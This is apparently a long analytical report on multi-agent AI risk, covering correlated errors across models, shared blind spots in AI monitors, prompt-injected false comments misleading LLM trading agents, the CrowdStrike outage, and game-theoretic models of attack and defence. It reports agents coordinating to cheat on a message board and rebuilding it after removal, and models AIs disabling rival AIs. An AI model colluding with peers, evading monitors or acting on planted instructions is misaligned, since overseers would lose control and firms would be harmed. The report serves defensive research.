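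In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson interprets these experiments as showing that the spread of misaligned ideas is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really arise and spread. That caveat seems right, because the researchers chose the ideas they tested, and these may differ from the ones that would catch on in a large population.

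### How far the results carry

Apart from the naming game and the consensus tests, almost all the results in this section come from groups of six or fewer agents. In a group that small, a compromise runs out of new agents to reach after a step or two, so these results can't show whether it would die out or keep growing in a large population. Niu and colleagues' test with grok-4.3 has the same limitation. The naming game has enough agents, but they choose between two words, neither of which is true or false.

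The groups are also unusually trusting. In the tests of wrong answers and leaked data, the agents were instructed to cooperate, couldn't stop listening to the attacker or call a supplier, and lost no money by being wrong. Few of the experiments include agents with opposed interests, and hardly any include agents told to defend themselves. This probably exaggerates how easily errors spread, given how much difference a short warning made to Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents. But most of the attackers were also limited to an assigned position and a fixed purpose, whereas a real attacker could look for the weakest agent and change tactics when one failed.

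Most of the groups also did not change their links in response to trouble. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TopoSHIELD* that a network that adjusts its links as risks appear reduced toxic output by 58 percent on GPT-4o and still completed over 90 percent of its tasks. Experiments with fixed links may therefore be a poor guide to what a well-run group could withstand.

The choice of model can matter more than the pattern of links. Replacing the complete network with a chain halved Llama's leaks, but replacing Llama with GPT-4o in the complete network cut leaks by more than four-fifths. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found no design that was safest for every model and type of task. Many of the models in these experiments are several generations old, so the exact percentages probably won't hold for current ones.

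I would therefore not rely on any rule that sparse groups are safer, or on any figure for the best number of links. The effect of distance is better supported, because it appears with wrong answers, leaked data and self-spreading ideas. The importance of well-connected agents is also better supported, at least when an attacker controls one. In the five-firm case, two agents deal with all the others: the retailer's agent and the security company's agent, which looks for weak spots in the rest. An agent that guards all the others has to be connected to all of them, so it needs at least as much protection as they do.

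## What happens when most agents run on the same few models

In the tests of leaked data, the choice of model mattered more than the pattern of links, so a careful firm would use such results to choose its model. Its competitors can read the same results, and if each firm picks the model that does best, most may end up with the same one. Any flaw left in that model will then affect every firm that uses it. This is common exposure, which removing links does not prevent.

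### Why more agents don't dilute a shared fault

Suppose a retailer asks several agents to estimate the cost of a delivery and takes the average. Each estimate is typically off by $10, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the average of 100 estimates is typically off by only $1. If the agents tend to be wrong in the same direction, much less of the error cancels.

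Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error, which here means its average square. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Squaring the sum of N errors produces N² products. In N of these, an error multiplies itself, which gives σ² on average. In the other N(N − 1), one agent's error multiplies another's, which gives ρσ² on average. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average:

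σ² [ (1 − ρ)/N + ρ ].

As N grows, the term (1 − ρ)/N approaches zero but ρ doesn't change, so the variance never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.3, the retailer's typical error is $6.08 with ten agents, $5.54 with a hundred and $5.48 with a million. The hundred agents do about as well as three independent ones would. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a finding that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information. By the formula, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

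Firms usually worry less about the typical error than about the worst cases. Expected shortfall measures these. With a threshold τ of 0.95, it is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. Nagaraj and Lee calculate it for a fleet of agents that share a model. With probability p, the model has a fault that adds M to the average agent's harm. Each agent also has accidents of its own, which cost μ on average and are unrelated to anyone else's. In a large fleet these accidents average out, so the harm per agent is M + μ when the shared fault occurs and μ when it doesn't. As long as p is no greater than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall approaches

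M·p/(1 − τ) + μ.

If M = 1, p = 0.03 and μ = 0.15, the worst five of 100 cases would be the three with the shared fault, at 1.15 each, and two ordinary ones at 0.15. Their average, the expected shortfall, is (3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15)/5 = 0.75, compared with an average of 0.18 over all 100 cases. The formula does not depend on fleet size, and Nagaraj and Lee got 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents. Without the shared fault, a large fleet's expected shortfall would be only 0.15. Nagaraj and Lee credit the underlying idea to Vasicek and Gordy, who derived it for banks with many small loans that all depend on the same economy.

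Using several models would help only if they failed at different times. If the same fleet divided its work equally between two models, each with an independent 3 percent chance of a fault, the expected shortfall would drop from 0.75 to 0.66. With five models, it would drop to 0.38, and the chance that at least one model fails would rise from 3 to 14 percent. The average loss would stay at 0.18, so the fleet would have more frequent but smaller failures.

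### Banks that diversify in the same way

Sensible behaviour by banks creates a version of this problem. A bank that lends only to farmers is in danger whenever farming does badly, so it is safer if it also lends to shops. But if every bank lends to both, they all end up with similar loans. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes it more likely that many banks will fail at once.

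For example, suppose two banks each hold 100 in loans, and a bank fails if it loses more than 8 in a year. There are two kinds of loan, one to farmers and one to shops. Each year, each kind has a 90 percent chance of losing nothing, an 8 percent chance of losing 10 per 100 lent, and a 2 percent chance of losing 30 per 100 lent, independently of the other. If one bank lends only to farmers and the other only to shops, each fails in 10 percent of years, and both fail in 1 percent.

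If each bank instead holds half of each kind, a loss of 10 on farm loans costs each bank only 5, and both survive. But a loss of 30 costs each bank 15, and both fail. Sharing therefore absorbs a small loss but spreads a large one, as in the complete network. Both banks also fail if both kinds lose 10 in the same year. Each bank now fails in only 4.6 percent of years, but the other always fails with it, so the chance of losing both has risen from 1 to 4.6 percent.

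Diversification still reduces the expected number of failures here, from 0.2 to 0.092 a year, but it does more harm than good if a double failure costs more than five times as much as a single one. Wagner finds more generally that when joint failures carry extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount may be very small.

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes the same conflict. Each bank lowers its own risk most by spreading its money evenly across all available assets, which makes the banks identical. If the harm to society rises steeply with the number of banks that fail together, it is better for banks to diversify differently from one another.

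Firms that buy AI models face a similar choice. A firm that splits its work evenly between the two best models is better protected against a fault in either. But if every firm does this, a serious fault in one model disrupts them all at once, and no unaffected competitor can take over the work. An individual firm has little reason to pick a slightly worse model for the sake of variety, since most of the benefit would go to others.

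### A hundred copies of one monitor

The same arithmetic applies to agents that guard other agents. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of attacks. If the misses are random, caused by chance variation in the text it generates, a hundred copies together will catch practically everything. But if the model consistently classifies those attacks as harmless, all hundred copies will miss them. An attacker who finds an attack of this kind can use it against every firm that has bought the monitor, which also makes a widely shared model a more attractive target.

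Different monitors lie somewhere between these extremes. If two monitors each miss a share p of attacks and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ p(1 − p).

Gorbett and colleagues use a general form of this equation to study how often two models accept the same false claim. With one of their methods, they found an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies these figures to two invented pairs of monitors.

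| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 8.2% | 0.27% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 9.8% | 0.37% |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 20% | 1% |

Compared with a pair from the same family, two monitors with independent errors would have fewer joint misses, by a little over half for the poor monitors and by a factor of 37 for the good ones. The better the monitors are individually, the more a second one's value depends on whether it misses different attacks. The table applies correlations measured on fairly inaccurate models to accurate ones, and nobody has established that this is valid for monitors that look for attacks.

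Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines a related arrangement in software development, where one model writes a program, another defends it and a third tries to break in. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake on a given task, and t the chance that the tester then misses it. Even if the two are independent on each task, the average chance that a mistake gets through is

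average(b × t) = average(b) × average(t) + Cov(b, t).

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the builder and tester tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose the builder's chance of making a mistake and the tester's chance of missing one are both 5 percent on nine tasks out of ten and 55 percent on the tenth. Each chance averages 10 percent. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 1 percent of tasks will end with an undetected mistake, but the true figure is 3.25 percent. The tester misses 32.5 percent of the builder's mistakes, whereas it would miss 10 percent if they were spread evenly over all tasks. Ghanem proposes measuring this gap by comparing how often a tester misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted.

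The effect long predates language models. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that training models on the same data would make shared failures even more common, since a model that tends to produce a flaw will also tend to fail to detect it. Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents and found substantial shared failure. No one has measured whether builder, defender and tester all fail together, and Ghanem calls that claim a hypothesis.

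In the five-firm case, the security company's agent would be a weak tester if it ran on the same model as the agents it attacks, because it might not find the tricks that fool them. Hiring a different vendor would solve only part of the problem because, as Ghanem notes, vendors' training data usually overlap. Ghanem recommends also using other kinds of checks, such as mathematical proofs and conventional programs that scan code for known flaws. The retailer's call to the supplier is one such check, since it doesn't depend on any model's reading of the shipping document.

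Nagaraj and Lee add that using different models may help less against persuasion than against technical attacks. A technical exploit targets one system and often fails on others, but a misleading story targets a task, such as changing a supplier's bank details, and may work on any model that does that task. How well such stories work across models still has to be tested.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

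*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

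Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they had different makers and designs. Buying from two companies also doesn't always mean getting two different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

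Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

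*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for accuracy and accounts for how confident a model is in each answer. The researchers divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. In the more accurate bands, the models' mistakes were more alike. The similarity also affected how models judged one another's answers. A large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a more capable Llama model's. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were.

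The comparison with chance can be challenged, because two people who have never met may well give the same wrong answer to a trick question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) repeated the analysis, accounting for the estimated difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the earlier study with Kim.

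However, Jo and colleagues show that this correction can hide flaws that the models share. A question's difficulty could be estimated only by counting how many models got it wrong, so if all the models share a flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost unrelated to one another, but the apparent correlation among them rose as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is some evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

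If two monitors both miss the same attack, it succeeds whether they share a flaw or the attack is hard for any model to recognise, but the cause affects which remedy would work. A second model with different training could correct a shared flaw, but it would do little against an attack that is hard for every model. For that, a firm would need better models or a check that doesn't rely on a model.

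Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They gave 15 openly available models from five families pairs of simple claims, exactly one of them true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the reverse. For their main comparison, they used simple classifiers to infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted. That share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

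Joint errors also depend on how often each model errs alone. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs, and picking two accurate models mattered far more than picking models from different families. The table of monitors gives reason to expect this at error rates near 20 percent. Variety could matter more for monitors that seldom err, because nearly all their joint misses come from correlation.

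The experiment also produced a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If two models both accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the test misses the error. These missed errors made up from about a fifth to nearly all of the shared errors, depending on the models and the method. A firm could use the test to prove that its monitors share a blind spot, but a pass would be only weak evidence that they don't.

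*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies or model families can overstate how varied a group of models is. An operator would do better to measure how often its own models fail together on the task they will be doing. Almost all the evidence so far comes from exam questions and short factual claims, and most of it comes from models that newer ones have replaced.

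### Traders that run on the same model

Unlike errors on an exam, trades in a market affect one another, because each trade moves the price that the next trader sees. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how similarly language models trade and how that similarity affects a market.

They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the trades. They then estimated how strongly each model traded to close the gap between price and value, and subtracted that part to leave the effect of everything else on its trades. These remainders cancel out in a large market if they are unrelated between models, but if they are correlated, they push the price in the same direction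 however many traders there are.

The remainders were correlated, and more strongly among more capable models. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning accounted for 58 percent of the variation in how strongly correlated each pair was. The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Averaging any number of these models would therefore reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones.

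Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how correlated they were. Ross and colleagues infer that buying from more companies doesn't address the main cause of the correlation.

These results are less certain than the statistics indicate. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and one unusual model could produce much of the trend. The evidence about companies is weaker still. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues had tens of thousands of pairs and did find a modest effect of sharing a company.

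The effect of capability also has a less worrying explanation. A weak model that trades erratically will have a low correlation with every other model, and five runs per scenario may not average out its noise. Stronger models may be more alike partly because they are more consistent. The researchers also subtracted only the response to the gap, so what remains includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, which good traders might well share.

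In the second part of the study, Ross and colleagues built a simulated market for one asset. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, while the others were all copies of one language model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The larger the share of language models, the closer the price stayed to the true value, so having them all act alike was an advantage when their information was true. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively whenever it saw a gap.

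The researchers then added eight comments to what every language model read in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. An agent that believed them would think an asset worth 120 was worth less than 100, and would sell at a price of 100 when it should buy. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times what it was with random traders alone. Every trade by a language model had moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, 68 percent of Gemini's trades did, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

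The false comments misled the agents and also contained instructions to trade on the lower value. Part of the result may therefore measure how readily models follow instructions in what they read, which would also explain why Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst. Following such instructions is still a real danger, since the attack on the five firms works the same way, but it differs from many models independently reaching the same wrong conclusion.

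The experiment also did not test whether a mixture of models would have been safer, since each market had only one. Ross and colleagues distinguish errors caused by a shared model from errors caused by shared surroundings, and mixing models removes only the first kind. Traders on ten different models who all read the same false reports could still make the same mistake. The experiment varied only the share of language models in the market, not the number of traders, so the claim that adding traders cannot dilute the error rests on the formula and the trading scenarios.

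### Identical investors that disagree

Copies of one model don't always act alike. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had 30 AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. All 30 ran on DeepSeek's R1 model with the same instructions and the model's randomness set to zero.

Each withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, which hurts those who stay. Everyone should leave if the fund's prospects are poor and stay if they are good enough. In between, an investor should do whatever most of the others do. The study rates prospects from 0 to 1, and this middle range runs from 0.5 to 0.77. At 0.55, for example, staying pays only if no more than 13 of the other investors leave.

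The investors all made the same choice when the prospects were clearly good or bad, but in the middle range some left and some stayed. Anand and colleagues read the model's written reasoning to find out why. Some investors expected the others to stay, some expected them to play it safe, and some assumed that each was equally likely to do either. The researchers attribute the differences to tiny numerical variations between runs of the model, which were enough to tip it from one defensible line of reasoning to another.

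When each investor instead received a slightly different private estimate of the prospects, they all reasoned the same way, each deciding to leave if its estimate was below a certain threshold. At 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

So the correlation between copies depends on the situation, and can be low where a question has several reasonable answers. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a million copies all panicking at once, though a fund that loses an unpredictable share of its investors still has problems. It is less reassuring about monitors. With a blind spot, the model probably treats one answer as clearly right, as it did when the investors all agreed, but here the answer is wrong.

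Anand and colleagues ran the same game with much simpler programs that learn by trial and error. These agreed more easily, but not always on the right choice. When the researchers added a chance that the fund would pay nothing, without changing its average return, the language models behaved as before. The simple programs came to withdraw almost regardless of the prospects, because after a few bad outcomes from staying they seldom tried it again. Each program learned from its own rewards, so they shared a learning method rather than a trained model, and that method led them to the same mistake.

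### Instances that go wrong together

In his review of recent incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson discusses the risk that copies of a model turn to harmful behaviour together. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face points to a danger from agents that behave acceptably elsewhere but go wrong in a particular situation, whereas much of the older work on AI risk was about an agent that pursues one hidden goal everywhere. If one copy goes wrong, others in the same situation are likely to do the same. Developers use evidence that a model has no consistent hidden goals to argue that it is safe, but that evidence would not rule out this kind of failure.

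He describes two ways this could happen. Agents might influence one another, as when one of the attacking agents gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Or something in their shared surroundings, such as a planted instruction in a code base that thousands of agents use, might affect each of them separately. The first is contagion and the second is common exposure, but in either case an observer would see many agents misbehaving at about the same time.

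The evidence from the attack fits either contagion or a common cause. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents that had gone wrong on their own. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. This would be expected if the model and the task kept producing the same behaviour, but agents that remembered the old board could also have rebuilt it. The difference matters to operators because shutting down a message board can stop contagion but leaves a common cause in place.

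The case is also a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models it had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote, and he calls some of his claims speculative.

His main recommendation is to always run a monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. Using a different model is already common practice, and there is a strong argument for it, since whatever compromises an agent might also compromise a monitor running on the same model. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that using a different family adds some protection, but much less than true independence would.

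### When the defence is the common exposure

The clearest example of a shared fault in defensive software is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, which did not involve language models. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. That day the company sent a faulty file to Falcon on its customers' Windows computers, which made the program read beyond the end of a list in memory. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where it can stop attacks early, the error crashed the whole computer.

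Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionately large because many of the crashed machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Computers at companies that had no dealings with each other failed in the same hour because the companies had bought the same security software. There was no attacker, and unlike NotPetya, the fault did not spread from one computer to the next. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update to a shared AI model in the same way, as a shock that hits the whole fleet at once.

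Both features that made the failure so large had a purpose. Falcon needed deep access to catch attackers, and the company sent such files to all its customers at once because protection against a new attack is most valuable on the day the attack appears. Firms that use AI monitors will also want broad access and fast updates. Releasing updates in stages, or setting rules for suppliers that many firms depend on, could reduce the danger but would make updates somewhat slower.

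A faulty AI monitor might be harder to notice than the CrowdStrike fault. Millions of computers showed blue screens, so the problem was obvious within minutes, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. A monitor that began to overlook one kind of attack after an update would keep running and reporting that all was well. Repairs after the CrowdStrike fault still took days at some companies, because many crashed computers could not start up properly to receive the corrected file and technicians had to fix them by hand. Macs and Linux computers, which had not received the file, kept working.

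## Attackers who pick their target and defenders who pick their spending

The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, so nobody chose the day it happened or the computers it hit. An attacker who controlled the same updates could have chosen both, after learning which hospitals and banks would take longest to recover. Most of the bank models treat the first loss as bad luck, so they describe accidents better than attacks. When an attacker chooses the first loss, defenders also have to choose what to protect and how much to spend on protecting it.

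### Who is ready first

The simplest contest of this kind is a race. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world of many powerful AIs to one with a single ruler, and they model whether many powers would last. In their model, an AI that completes an attack permanently disables its rival, unless the rival has already completed a defence.

Let A be the time an attack takes to prepare and carry out, D the time a defence takes, and L the laggard's delay behind the leader. The leader's attack is ready after A days and the laggard's defence after L + D days, so the leader wins if

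A < L + D.

If the laggard attacks while the leader builds a defence, the delay counts against the attacker, and the laggard wins only if

A + L < D.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3, and the laggard is 15 days behind the leader. The laggard's defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack. If the attack takes only 6 days and the laggard is 60 days behind, the defence is ready on day 63, 57 days too late. With modest uncertainty about each number, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance that the leader wins at about 0.3 percent in the first case and almost 100 percent in the second. Defence is faster than attack in both cases, so for several powers to last, the laggards must also be close behind.

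Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defence will often be slower than attack, at least in computer security. They draw on Garfinkel and Dafoe, who argue that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little and defenders may have it when both invest a lot. For example, suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. If each finds one, the attacker's flaw is still open 90 percent of the time. If each finds nine, there is still a 90 percent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. The program is safe only once the defender has repaired all ten. Buterin's developer avoids this problem by searching the code before releasing it.

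An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. If it valued a failed attack at 50 instead, any chance above 20 percent would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leading AI will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

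Having more rivals also helps deter a leader from attacking. A leader with a 90 percent chance of beating each rival has a 66 percent chance of beating all of four rivals and a 59 percent chance of beating all of five, so in this example a fifth rival is enough to deter it. That calculation holds only if the rivals' weaknesses are independent. If all five run on the same model and one flaw defeats them all, the chance stays at 90 percent.

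In the model, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is also less likely to attack, because its attack may come too late and it may be destroyed while it has no defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend keeping AIs uncertain about one another's strength. Political scientists often recommend the opposite, because rivals who know each other's strength can agree on terms without fighting. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that AIs cannot make deals they will keep. If they could, secrecy might make war more likely.

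The model also assumes that a completed defence stops every later attack, which no software patch does. More AI projects would shorten the laggards' delays, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that they would also make it harder to detect and disable dangerous AIs and to reach an agreement not to build them.

### Where to put the defence

The race leaves out where the attacker strikes. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks*, model a designer who chooses the links of a network and decides where to station a limited number of defence units. An attacker studies the result and then sends in its own units. Undefended nodes fall to any attack that reaches them. When a attack units meet d defence units at a node, the attack succeeds with probability

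a<sup>γ</sup> / (a<sup>γ</sup> + d<sup>γ</sup>).

The number γ measures how much superior force affects who wins a fight. If γ is near zero, every fight is close to a coin toss, and if it is large, the stronger side nearly always wins. The losing side's units are destroyed, and victorious attackers move on to the next node. The designer wants to keep as many nodes as possible connected, because a large connected group is worth more than the same nodes split into smaller groups. A common assumption is that a group's value is the square of its size.

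Goyal and Vigier find that the best design is often a star with all the defence at the hub. Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015), in *Conflict and Networks*, explain the advantage by comparing the star with a network of two linked hubs, each with half the defence and half of the outer nodes. Suppose the two sides have equal forces. In the star, one even fight decides everything, so the whole network survives half the time. With two hubs, the attacker divides its units between them. Both hubs survive a quarter of the time and both fall a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, one hub falls, and the attackers who took it get a second even fight, this time for the other hub. Overall, the whole network survives a quarter of the time, half of it survives another quarter, and everything is lost half the time.

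However, Goyal and Vigier show that several hubs, or several separate parts, can be better, depending on how fights are decided, how value grows with size and how many units each side has. The hypothetical cases below apply their contest formula to 100 agents and leave out the few outer agents that the attacker takes at the start.

| Forces | γ | Average value of a protected star | Average value of the alternative |
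|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any | 5,000 | 3,125 (two linked hubs) |
| Defender has 2 units, attacker has 1 | Near 0 | 5,000 | 5,625 (two linked hubs) |
| Attacker has 2 units, defender has 1 | 5 | 303 | 1,250 (four separate parts) |

In the second case, another defence unit at the same hub would hardly improve that hub's odds, so the unit does more good guarding another hub. In the third, a single hub is almost certain to fall, but two attack units can take only two of the four separate parts, so the other two survive even undefended. Separate parts also do better when links add little value. If value is the number of surviving agents and γ is 1, an average of 33 agents survive in the third case with the star and 50 with the four parts.

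It is harder to say what counts as more force for AI agents than for armies. Ten copies of one monitor at a gateway would share its blind spots, which is like having a low γ and weakens the case for putting them all in one place. Ten different kinds of check would be closer to Goyal and Vigier's strong hub.

Firms can seldom redesign a network from scratch. Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *How do you defend a network?*, study which nodes to protect in an existing one. They use separators, which are sets of nodes whose loss would split the network. If a defender protects at least one node in every separator, the surviving nodes stay connected. In the five-firm case, the only way to split the network is to remove both the retailer's agent and the security company's agent, which would cut off the bank, so protecting either agent is enough. But this covers only attacks that shut agents down,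 and a deceived agent that stays connected may do more harm than one that has stopped working.

### When a shared model is worth attacking

Goyal and Vigier's attacker has a fixed force and only one network to attack, so a valuable hub doesn't attract additional attacks. Nagaraj and Lee let the attacker decide whether the hub, a foundation model on which K agents depend, is worth attacking instead of a single agent.

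Breaking the shared model does harm M to each of the K agents. It costs the attacker C<sub>m</sub>, plus an expected punishment F. Attacking one agent does harm v and costs C<sub>a</sub>, and the risk of punishment is negligible. If the attacker values each unit of harm at λ, the shared model is the better target when

λMK − C<sub>m</sub> − F > λv − C<sub>a</sub>.

Solving for K gives the number of dependent agents above which the attacker prefers the shared model:

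K* = (C<sub>m</sub> + F − C<sub>a</sub> + λv) / (λM).

For example, suppose the shared model costs 20 to break and the expected punishment is 10, while attacking a single agent costs 1 and causes harm of 4. With λ and M both equal to 1, the threshold is 20 + 10 − 1 + 4 = 33 agents. For a saboteur who values harm ten times as much and doesn't fear punishment, it is (20 − 1 + 40)/10 = 5.9. In Nagaraj and Lee's own illustration, the threshold is 35.8 agents for a criminal who wants money and fears punishment, and 4.7 for an attacker who wants disruption and hardly cares about the cost.

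The threshold rises when the shared model is harder to break or when its attackers are more likely to be caught and punished. But if firms make their individual agents harder to attack without also strengthening the shared model, C<sub>a</sub> rises and the threshold falls, which makes the shared model a relatively more attractive target.

Nagaraj and Lee also suppose that attackers try harder as the prize grows. For a fleet with a fixed 3 percent chance of a shared fault, the expected shortfall per agent is 0.75 at any fleet size. If the chance instead rises in proportion to the number of agents, reaching 3 percent at 60, the expected shortfall per agent is 0.16 with one agent, 0.75 with 60 and 1.15 with 100 or more. Adding agents would then make each one less safe, even if the agents themselves did not change.

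That conclusion depends on how defence grows. A provider with more customers can afford more protection. Suppose each customer pays for enough protection to raise the attacker's cost by s. The cost of breaking the model is then sK, and the attacker gains (λM − s)K before punishment. If s is at least λM, additional customers never make the attack more attractive. So a large provider can be safer than many small ones, as Goyal and Vigier's star suggests, if its protection grows fast enough as it adds customers. This is harder against a saboteur, whose high λ requires a larger s.

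Past incidents may be a poor guide to the danger. According to Nagaraj and Lee, most attacks come from criminals who prefer small, soft targets, so the record contains little about attackers who would target the shared model. In their example, a saboteur succeeds in 4 percent of cases and causes a loss of 10, more than any criminal could. The average loss in the worst 4 percent of cases is then 10 whatever the criminals do, so years of data on the other 96 percent would not help estimate it. The argument does not establish that the saboteur's share is 4 percent rather than 0.04 percent, only that a quiet record is weak evidence for the lower figure.

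### Choosing where to start

An attacker who goes after individual agents can still choose which one to compromise first. When the branching ratio β is above 1, compromising a random agent causes a large outbreak with probability S, and the outbreak then reaches a share S of the agents. The average share reached is therefore S². An attacker who knows which agents belong to the large connected cluster can start there and reach a share S every time.

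| Branching ratio | Random start, average share reached (S²) | Chosen start (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 31% |
| 1.6 | 41% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% |

Choosing the target matters most just above the threshold, where it triples the average damage. With β = 2, most random starts succeed. An attacker without a map of the links can also compensate by trying repeatedly. With β = 1.2, there is about an 85 percent chance that at least one of five random starts lands in the large cluster. Keeping the links secret therefore protects agents only if each attempt takes substantial resources or is likely to expose the attacker.

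Attackers can also work on β itself, for instance by writing more persuasive messages. From a ratio β<sub>0</sub> below 1, they have to raise the chance of transmission by a proportion

(1 − β<sub>0</sub>) / β<sub>0</sub>

to make large outbreaks possible. This is 67 percent for a ratio of 0.6 and only 11 percent for a ratio of 0.9. Both networks are safe from a large accidental outbreak, but an attacker who can improve a message by a fifth has defeated the second one. A designer who expects attacks therefore needs to keep the ratio well below 1, and to measure it with messages from someone who is trying to make them spread.

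### Why each firm may buy too little protection

So far a single defender has made all the decisions, but in the five-firm case each firm pays for its own agent's protection and the other firms get part of the benefit. Economists call this interdependent security, and Nagaraj and Lee credit Kunreuther and Heal (2003) with identifying the problem.

Suppose two firms each have a 20 percent chance of a break-in, which protection would prevent. Half of break-ins spread to the other firm, whether or not it is protected. A compromised firm loses 100, however many times the attacker gets in. If neither firm buys protection, each is compromised with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28 percent. If only one buys protection, it still has a 10 percent risk from its neighbour, so its expected loss falls by 18, from 28 to 10. If its neighbour is already protected, buying protection reduces its expected loss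 by 20, from 20 to zero.

What happens depends on the price:

- Below 18, both firms buy protection.
- Between 18 and 20, each buys it only if the other does. They may both buy it or both go without, although both are better off with it.
- Between 20 and 28, neither buys it, although each would be better off if both did.

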